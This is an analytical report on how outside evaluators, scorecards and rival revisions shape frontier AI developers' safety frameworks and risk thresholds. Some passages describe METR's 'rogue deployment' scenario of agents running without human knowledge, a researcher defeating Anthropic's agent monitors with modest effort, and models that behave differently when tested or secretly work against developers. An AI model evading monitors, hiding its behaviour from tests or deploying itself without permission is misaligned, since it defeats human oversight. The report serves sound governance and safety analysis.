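METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British AI safety institutes to check its models for key risks. Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as its evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The table combines these lists with other published records, but it is incomplete because some of this work is private.

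| Evaluator | Developers | Documented work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Tests of AI agents, reviews of companies' risk reports, tests of internal monitoring |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Tests for deception and sabotage |
| SecureBio | Anthropic, and OpenAI through the Virology Capabilities Test | Biology |
| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | OpenAI | Tests of o3 before release |
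| UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI and other leading developers | Tests of o3 and other models |
| US AI Safety Institute (since renamed) | OpenAI | Tests of o3 before release |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Red-teaming, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review of internal alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models |

G42 is the sixth developer with a documented link to METR, which it credited with help on its framework. That leaves only Microsoft and Magic without one.

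The link looks less significant because METR has historically measured what AI agents can do on a computer, up to fully autonomous AI research. SecureBio is the only organisation in the table that specialises in biology. Other evaluators sometimes cover biology, and OpenAI included the feasibility of laboratory planning among the outside assessments of GPT-5, but most of those assessments concerned autonomy, deception and cyberattacks.

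Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all worked with METR, but sharing an evaluator has not led them to a common threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold rate match only under particular assumptions, and Google DeepMind gives no number. If the companies had taken their thresholds from METR, their thresholds in this area should be the ones that match best. Most of METR's published reviews came after the first thresholds, so later revisions could still move closer together.

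### Influence on thresholds and on determinations

An evaluator that persuades a company to treat a doubling of research speed as dangerous has influenced the company's threshold. If it then measures the company's actual speed-up and reports a 1.5-fold increase, it has also influenced the company's determination of whether the threshold has been crossed. Two companies with different thresholds could therefore reach the same conclusion about their models because they trusted the same measurement, while different evaluators could lead companies with identical thresholds to different conclusions.

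Outside organisations can influence a threshold most directly by advising the company that is drafting it. METR prototyped the idea behind safety frameworks and has been involved in them from the start. Commenting on a draft takes much less work than testing a model, so a small organisation can advise many companies. The advice is usually private, though, and the public knows about METR's help to G42 only because G42 chose to mention it.

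Evaluators can also spread a particular threat scenario. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. No company had to turn this scenario into a threshold, but staff at all four put substantial effort into the exercise. If several of their frameworks later include a threshold for rogue deployments, METR would therefore be a likely source.

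Shared tests mostly affect determinations. OpenAI says that outside tests, such as METR's measure of how long a task an agent can complete, supplement the ones it runs under its Preparedness Framework. The company makes the final decision, but a widely used outside result is hard to ignore. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at large scale, and at least one government unit uses it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Sharing software makes results easier to repeat, but it also means that a government and METR could agree partly because they used the same tool.

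The need for comparable results may be the most gradual influence on thresholds. In METR's exercise, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. An evaluator with several clients will naturally ask each for the same records. Once a company collects those records, a threshold that uses them is easier to apply than one that doesn't.

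### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

The clearest disagreements between an evaluator and a developer are about whether a model has passed a threshold. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on this several times, with access to non-public material. In 2025, for example, METR received the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the company's upper autonomy threshold.

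Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone, but agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

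Without an outside reviewer, a reader could easily have considered Anthropic's determination well supported. But METR's agreement was not fully independent either, because it drew on material that Anthropic chose to share.

The second disagreement concerned the threshold more directly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

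According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

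An estimate of 1.97 can hardly settle whether the true figure is above 2. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.2, there would be about a 44% chance that it was. The 0.2 is invented, but most realistic values would give a similar answer. METR and Anthropic could therefore disagree while using the same threshold if they treated the uncertainty differently.

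Disagreements between two evaluators are harder to find, partly because developers tend to give them different jobs. OpenAI's current assessors, for example, each cover a different subject. If METR and Apollo Research don't contradict each other in their work for OpenAI, that may only be because they were answering different questions.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR conducted its earliest tests, on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, under non-disclosure agreements and asked people not to call the tests audits. Evaluators have since gained more access and more freedom to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators with employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

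Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, made its own argument for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It pointed out that evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But a model can cause harm inside the company long before then, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

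The table gives the main terms of the arrangements announced in October and November. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Evaluator and host | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes its assessments without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
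| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Two public reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR publishes independently, subject to redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal only | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
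| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who analyse the inside of models during training | Some public findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could list which important evidence it had to leave out, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

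OpenAI's terms are tighter. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can also send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

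Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise described the pilot as much more restrictive.

The four assessments at OpenAI cover misaligned behaviour, monitoring and OpenAI's tests for both, not biological weapons. Embedded assessors also arrived more than a year after the last of the eight biological thresholds, so they cannot have caused those thresholds. They are more likely to influence future thresholds for automated research or loss of control.

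### Staff, funders and free access

Evaluators, funders and developers draw on an overlapping group of people. Karnofsky, who wrote the paper on tripwires, once ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and works at Anthropic today. Gyges (2026) writes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at Coefficient. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

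METR also competes with AI companies for recruits because, as Barnes, its founder, reasonably argues, evaluators need people who understand the latest research well enough to check a company's arguments. People trained in the same methods may also share assumptions about which dangers matter, as DiMaggio and Powell's account of normative pressure would predict.

The funding overlaps too. METR received its first large institutional grant through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that also supported RAND's work on AI misuse, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its later supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, which is also an evaluator. METR has helped companies with their frameworks, and it also has a small contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, one of the bodies that oversee those companies.

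Coefficient Giving has awarded at least $34.6 million in grants since March 2025 to Epoch AI, a research group that built a benchmark with METR, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. Gyges writes that Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and that METR's recent income includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money to reach METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

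METR has not accepted payment from AI companies, but it uses significant free access to their models. Gyges objects that this access is worth a lot of money, since it is the companies' main product. This is a fair point, although nobody can test a model without using it. Barnes earlier said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, with some restrictions, but it now accepts none from employees of frontier companies.

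Accenture's arrangement is more commercial. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. A company that invests that much alongside a client has more to lose from a dispute with that client than a charity that takes no fee does.

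Because of these links, when METR, a government institute and a developer agree about a danger, they may not have reached that view independently. None of the links shows that a funder or former colleague chose a threshold.

### Benefits and risks of sharing an evaluator

The best reason to share evaluators is that very few people can do the work. Another is that evaluators learn from each client. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR then ran a similar exercise at OpenAI. A team that has found weaknesses in one company's monitors knows better where to look in another's, even if it can't disclose the details.

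A shared evaluator can also compare companies that hide their evidence from each other. METR could, in principle, notice that two developers had reached different determinations about equally capable models. But it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies in its Frontier Risk Report. METR explained that it depends on strong working relationships with them, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It also let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. METR stands by the report's conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing all this, but readers were less able to compare the companies than METR was.

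The main risk is that all the developers miss the same dangers. Suppose four developers each have a dangerous model, and any evaluator has a 20% chance of missing the danger. The table compares one evaluator whose mistake would affect all four developers with four evaluators whose mistakes are unrelated.

| | One shared evaluator | Four separate evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of dangerous models missed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
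| Chance of missing at least one | 20% | 59% |
| Chance of missing all four | 20% | 0.16% |

Sharing an evaluator doesn't change the average number of mistakes, but it makes them happen together. With separate evaluators, it would be more common for at least one to miss a problem, but at least one would almost always find and report it. This helps only if the others hear about it and take it seriously, which is one reason publication rights matter. The comparison also assumes that four separate evaluators would each be as good as a shared one, and splitting up a small pool of experts could easily make each one worse.

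An evaluator may also become the only judge of its own method. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also worried that people were talking about auditing before there were clear claims to audit. If METR devises the test, runs it on secret data and interprets the result, outsiders have to trust its judgement at each step. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, made the related point that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

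Gyges goes further and argues that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic at all, because it is too close to the company, has only about 35 employees and can lose its access whenever Anthropic chooses. Two months later, in its November review, METR publicly disputed Anthropic's account of the company's own threshold, which is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. But the objections about staff and authority still stand, and METR couldn't make Anthropic change its determination.

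More evaluators would help most if some of them examined the same thing. OpenAI's pilot comes close: METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo is studying whether training encourages models to subvert their safeguards. If both teams studied the same run and recorded their conclusions before discussing them, their agreement would be much stronger evidence than two reports on separate subjects.

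## Comparisons and scorecards as pressure to conform

Anyone can compare published frameworks without the permission that evaluators need to look inside a company. METR has compared them since August 2024, and other organisations later began to grade them. A developer that notices its framework lacks a section its rivals have may add one without any reason of its own. It would then be imitating those rivals or using the grader's criteria as a template.

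Comparisons probably helped later developers decide which sections to include. There is little sign that the comparisons changed any threshold, and some thresholds became vaguer as comparisons grew more common.

### From three frameworks to a checklist

METR's first comparison covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR identified eight components that their frameworks shared and quoted the relevant passages under each. It later expanded the list to nine by separating the conditions for halting development from those for halting deployment. METR meant the comparison as a description, and has since written that listing a framework is not an endorsement and that it hopes its collection will encourage "dialogue, comparison, and critique".

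A list of what existing safety frameworks have in common can become a norm without anyone deciding that it should. It is an obvious place for someone drafting a new framework to find out what one normally contains. Once a few drafters have followed the list, leaving out an item on it looks odder than before.

Within three months of its publication, METR's comparison of what a few companies did had fed into advice for every company. In its November 2024 brief on the components of a framework, the Frontier Model Forum referred readers to the comparison for examples, called capability thresholds "current best practice" and advised that frameworks "should" define them. It also noted that a commitment to restrict development or deployment was "present in all existing safety frameworks".

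| Date | Document | Link to earlier documents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | METR's comparison of three frameworks | Quotes all three |
| November 2024 | The Forum's brief on components | Cites METR's comparison |
| February 2025 | Frameworks from six more developers | Plausible but unproven |
| March 2025 | METR's comparison of twelve frameworks | Looks for the components found in August |
| August 2025 | METR's example framework | Uses METR's comparison as a secondary source |
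| December 2025 | METR's updated comparison of twelve frameworks | Looks for the same components again |

The link in February 2025 is uncertain. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft belonged to the Forum, and G42 had METR's help, so all four had easy access to the list. But they had also signed the Seoul commitments, which could have given them much the same structure. The later links are clearer, because METR (2025) cited the comparison in its example framework, as it did in its draft for less advanced developers. An earlier version of the example framework came out in English, French and Chinese, so the list could reach well beyond the companies it first described.

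METR's August comparison may also have spread some wording. It quoted OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's biological thresholds in full, and both included a condition about people with little training, so a newcomer could have found the idea of non-expert uplift in one short document. Microsoft could also have found OpenAI's phrase "highly dangerous novel threat" there, but not the phrases it shares with Anthropic's October 2024 policy.

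Ideas on METR's list did not always spread, however. In August 2024 METR described four dangers that the three companies covered: biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other servers and earns money to keep running. If the comparison had set a norm, the February frameworks should have covered all four. In METR's March table, none of their six entries names autonomous replication, though Microsoft's covers advanced autonomy more generally. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind no longer named it either.

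### The graders and their criteria

In 2024 the Centre for the Governance of AI published a proposal for grading frameworks, before most developers had one to grade. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* has seven criteria, each with grades from A to F:

- Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it.
- Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company is likely to follow it.
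- Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can check.

The credibility criterion works against conformity. Graders look for a causal explanation of how the framework reduces risk, experiments that support the explanation, and agreement among experts, which counts as weaker evidence. A framework that matches those of all its rivals could therefore still get a poor grade. The rubric also includes a warning that graders who discuss their grades as a panel may move toward the views of the leading experts instead of the strongest arguments.

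SaferAI, the non-profit that helped G42 with its framework, has graded AI companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, so its standard doesn't depend on what AI companies already do. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

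They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve:

peer ceiling = Σ (weight of criterion *j* × highest score any company achieved on *j*)

The result was 51%. METR's list took almost the opposite approach. It started from what three companies had in common, so it left out good ideas that only one of them had. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework included a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk. This was not one of METR's common elements, and OpenAI later dropped it. All twelve companies now score 0% or 10% on looking for unknown risks.

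| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation (including thresholds) | 17% | 28% | 11 points |

Because the four dimensions have equal weight, a company at the median could raise its overall score five times as much by copying the best governance practices as by copying the best risk analysis practices. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can borrow committees and audits from older industries, but that good methods for setting AI thresholds may not exist yet. A developer that wanted a better score would sensibly start with governance.

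The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies in six domains, including safety frameworks. The institute's stated aim is "creating reputational pressure" to meet higher standards. In July 2026 the grades for safety frameworks were B- for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, C- for Meta and D for xAI. Alibaba and Z.ai received a D- without having published a framework, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation. Having a framework therefore did little by itself to raise xAI's grade.

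These graders are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel did the scoring. One panel member, Robert Trager, also works with the Centre for the Governance of AI. If both graders criticise the same weakness, that should count for less than two independent findings.

Scorecards can disagree. SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while the institute's panel ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. AI Lab Watch, a third scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they graded only written commitments, whereas the others also considered factors such as published safety research. These differences probably weaken the pressure to conform, because a company can cite whichever ranking suits it.

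### What a scorecard effect would look like

*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is the classic study of how rankings change the organisations they rank. It examined American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* ranked every year, partly on their students' test scores. In response, schools spent more on scholarships for applicants with high scores. Some moved weaker applicants into part-time programmes, where their scores did not count toward the ranking. The ranking also reinforced itself, because it relied partly on surveys of reputation, and people who knew little about a school could judge it by its previous rank.

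If scorecards affected AI developers in a similar way, developers would add the elements that graders look for, starting with the easiest, and change little else. They might do this soon after a poor grade, adopt the graders' vocabulary, or cite a comparison as their reason for a change.

Safety grades could easily affect AI developers less than rankings affected law schools, because a lower rank could deter applicants, while few customers are likely to choose a chatbot by its safety grade. But Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies do respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Developers may also have anticipated the grades. By February 2025 the rubric was public and the Future of Life Institute had published its first index, so companies drafting frameworks could expect someone to grade them. If they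 took this into account in their first versions, the effect would not show up as changes in later revisions.

### How developers responded

xAI's revision fits the expected order of events best. In March 2025 METR found no accountability arrangements in its draft. The Future of Life Institute published a new index in July, xAI released its finished framework in August, and by December METR found accountability arrangements in all twelve frameworks. But xAI had called its first version a draft, so it presumably meant to finish it anyway.

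NVIDIA and Cohere also filled gaps that METR had listed, but these two and xAI had 16 of the 24 gaps in the March comparison. Most of the additions would probably have come from these three companies even if nobody there had read the comparison.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. That made it the only developer to cover all four risk domains that SaferAI suggests (the others are CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control). The EU's Code of Practice lists the same four, so the law is at least as good an explanation for the addition as SaferAI's scorecard.

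The clearest case of a grader influencing a developer is G42, but the influence came through SaferAI's help with drafting G42's framework rather than through a bad grade. SaferAI, which discloses its role, ranked the framework third, with 24%. The framework scored 90% for both its risk committee and its annual external audits, but 18% for risk analysis and evaluation, about the same as the median company. These scores fit G42's own account of the help it received.

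Other companies had not widely copied these strengths. Meta received partial credit for a similar committee, and the remaining ten scored zero. Many of the practices worth copying came from outside the leading group. A developer other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta scored highest on 24 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

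Companies have responded most directly to scorecards by answering their questionnaires. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time. Taking part is one of the index's indicators, and it is far easier than adopting a stricter threshold. In 2026, five of the nine companies answered, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

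No developer seems to have said publicly that it changed its framework because of a poor grade, though few would want to credit a critic. Even the Future of Life Institute, which has an incentive to notice its own influence, linked the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

Grades did not generally improve either. Of the eight companies the institute graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta received a higher overall grade the second time. Three companies' grades stayed the same and four fell. Part of the decline could come from changes to the index, which gained a panel member and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

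### More sections, weaker commitments

A developer can respond to a comparison by adding a section on accountability without committing to anything demanding. Two developers revised their frameworks during SaferAI's study, so Stelling and colleagues could compare the versions.

| Developer | Subject | Earlier version (February 2025) | Later version (August or September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for automated AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
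| Google DeepMind | Updates to safety cases | The company will update them | The company may update them if it considers this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | Oversight | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to external red-teaming | xAI may give outside red teams unredacted documents |
| xAI | Telling law enforcement | Immediately | xAI "may notify" them |

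METR's checklist would not show most of these changes. Google DeepMind still had capability thresholds after the revision, so it kept its place in the checklist's row for them. The revision broadened the company's coverage of risks, but it also removed the figure that made one threshold measurable and would have made it easier to compare with Anthropic's doubling.

xAI's revision is an even clearer case. The company gained accountability arrangements on METR's list, but its scores on SaferAI's criteria for outside verification fell. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's draft had contained specific capability thresholds, which its Grok 4 model exceeded on cyber evaluations. xAI released that model in July 2025 and left those thresholds out of the finished framework a month later.

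A company may weaken its public text without becoming less careful. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, its internal practice may have stayed the same or improved, and it may have learned that its first promise made little sense. Their main objection is that neither company explained its changes clearly enough for outsiders to tell whether it had become less careful. In February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, it did publish its reasons at length.

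The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as erosion of the voluntary system before governments had built a lasting replacement. If reputational pressure was pushing these four companies to keep their pledges, other pressures outweighed it. A strict promise to pause can cost a company months of sales, while writing a section about its oversight committee takes some staff time.

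Graders try to reward strictness. SaferAI gives less credit for commitments worded "may consider" than for those worded "will". The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable and tiered by risk, and gave Anthropic similar advice. If all four followed the advice, their thresholds would become more alike in form and much easier to compare.

Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies commit to a practice, not whether they carry it out well, so a company can earn credit for a clear threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. Suppose one developer set its threshold at a tenfold increase in a novice's chance of making a weapon, and another set its threshold at a "significant" increase. The tenfold threshold would be easier to measure, but it could let through a model that the vaguer one would have caught. The rubric's credibility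 criterion is meant to expose this kind of mistake, but to apply it, graders would need evidence about how large an increase is dangerous, which the developers lack too.

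## Who moved first when thresholds were revised or declared reached

If developers imitate a leader, their thresholds should change after the leader's and in the same direction, while developers that respond separately should sometimes move in opposite directions. Developers have mostly made their own choices about risk categories. Their 2025 declarations about biological weapons came much closer together and are harder to explain.

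### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The table lists the main changes at seven developers. For the three developers with several versions of their safety frameworks, the dates come from Anthropic's change log, Google DeepMind's list of versions and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Date | Developer | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind, v2.0 | Recommends a security level for each threshold. The biological threshold now concerns a "low-resourced actor" |
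| February 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | First frameworks |
| February 2025 | xAI | Draft with numerical thresholds |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, v2.1 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and splits the one for automated AI research in two |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, v2 | Removes persuasion, stops tracking nuclear and radiological threats, and reduces the risk levels to two |
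| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, v2.2 | Narrows a security standard but leaves the thresholds alone |
| August 2025 | xAI | Finished framework, without the draft's capability thresholds |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, v3.0 | Adds harmful manipulation and removes the twofold figure for automated AI research |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, v3.0 | Removes cyber, radiological and nuclear risks, adds sabotage by AI, and merges the two AI research thresholds |
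| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic, v3.1 | Clarifies the AI research threshold |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, v3.1 | Adds lower "tracked" levels in some domains |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic, v3.3 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, v3.4 | Revises the AI research threshold again |

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have only one entry each, but they may have made other changes to their frameworks. METR's December 2025 comparison quotes much the same biological thresholds for Meta and Microsoft as the Frontier Model Forum had recorded in May. But the Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Meta had weakened or abandoned its pledge to pause.

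Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026, so almost any rival's revision in that period would fall within weeks of one of Anthropic's. Close timing is therefore poor evidence of a connection unless the changes also match. Google DeepMind's April revision came between two of Anthropic's and had little in common with either.

Developers read each other's frameworks. The first footnote of Google DeepMind's September 2025 version cites texts from Anthropic, OpenAI, METR, the Forum and the British government. The company also said its February revision followed work with experts in industry, academia and government (Google DeepMind (2025)). Developers can still disagree with their rivals' frameworks, as the treatment of persuasion shows.

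### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's framework covered persuasion from its first version until April 2025, when OpenAI removed it. The new version tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not say which of these criteria persuasion failed. The last seems most likely, since propaganda usually takes time to work and other people can answer it. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

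Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2025) said the addition built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory" in March 2026, when it described a newer experiment. Researchers measured participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to a model steered toward manipulation or to a comparison group without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour.

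Google DeepMind and OpenAI seem to disagree about whether harmful manipulation belongs in a safety framework, which is evidence against both coordination and imitation here. The EU's Code of Practice also lists harmful manipulation, and it may have influenced Google DeepMind more than any rival did. OpenAI keeps a separate framework for the Code, so it presumably has to assess manipulation there too.

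None of the other five developers had followed either move by December 2025. In METR's table, none of them listed persuasion or manipulation as a separate risk, so they had nothing to remove when OpenAI dropped it, and they did not add it after Google DeepMind did.

### Anthropic's removal of cyber, radiological and nuclear risks

Anthropic's version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyber operations. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave no reason for this, and suggest it may have decided such risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. The policy's current wording supports this, because it uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. California's SB 53 sets a much lower bar, which includes more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and a cyberattack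 could do that much damage without coming close to Anthropic's definition.

The removal also changed less than it might seem to, because Anthropic had listed cyber operations for at least sixteen months without setting a threshold. In the old text, Anthropic described the right level as "not clear at present", as Anterola and colleagues record.

Still, the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, had named cyberattacks as a consensus domain in November 2024. Leaving out cyberattacks did not break the consensus as the Forum described it in June 2025, when each member's framework covered at least two of three domains, because Anthropic still covers biological weapons and automated research. A consensus this loose puts very little pressure on members to keep their frameworks alike.

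Anthropic's main rivals did not follow it. Google DeepMind kept its cyber threshold, and OpenAI began to apply its most severe one. In August 2026 OpenAI warned that its model Astra might have reached that threshold. The company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

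This declaration gives little evidence about imitation, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no equivalent threshold to declare reached. Anthropic's July policy and Google DeepMind's April policy both predate it. OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but in September it still applied the April 2025 version.

The change to radiological and nuclear weapons looks more like one developer following another. OpenAI demoted both to research topics in April 2025. METR's example framework left them out in August 2025, and Anthropic removed them ten months after OpenAI's change. METR reasoned that a radiological weapon would probably kill relatively few people, and that a model could not solve the main problem in making a nuclear weapon, which is getting the material.

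Anthropic may have followed OpenAI, accepted reasons like METR's, or reached the same conclusion alone. Any influence OpenAI's example had was limited, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon still covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon in December 2025. In Amazon's 2026 trial, the model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons. That result shows that two careful organisations can define the category differently, but it doesn't refute METR's reasoning, which concerns how many people such a weapon would kill.

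### Thresholds removed as models approached them

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its lower threshold for automated AI research, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that threshold with a single one, roughly the old upper threshold, for a model that could compress two years of progress into one.

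Under the old policy, reaching the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note that the company no longer commits to this, though its new risk reports may cover some of the same points.

xAI had done something similar in 2025, when it dropped the draft cyber thresholds that its Grok 4 model had exceeded. Neither company needed the other's example, because each had a threshold that was about to become inconvenient. They resemble Weber's people opening umbrellas in the same shower, though with a less innocent motive available.

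Anthropic explained the wider change by arguing that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. It also argued, in Williams and Freund's account, that costly safeguards had given it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached. Removing the threshold removes that incentive, but it also removes a point at which outsiders could have held the company to a promise. Williams and Freund became more positive about the revision after studying it, mainly because of the new reports and published safety goals.

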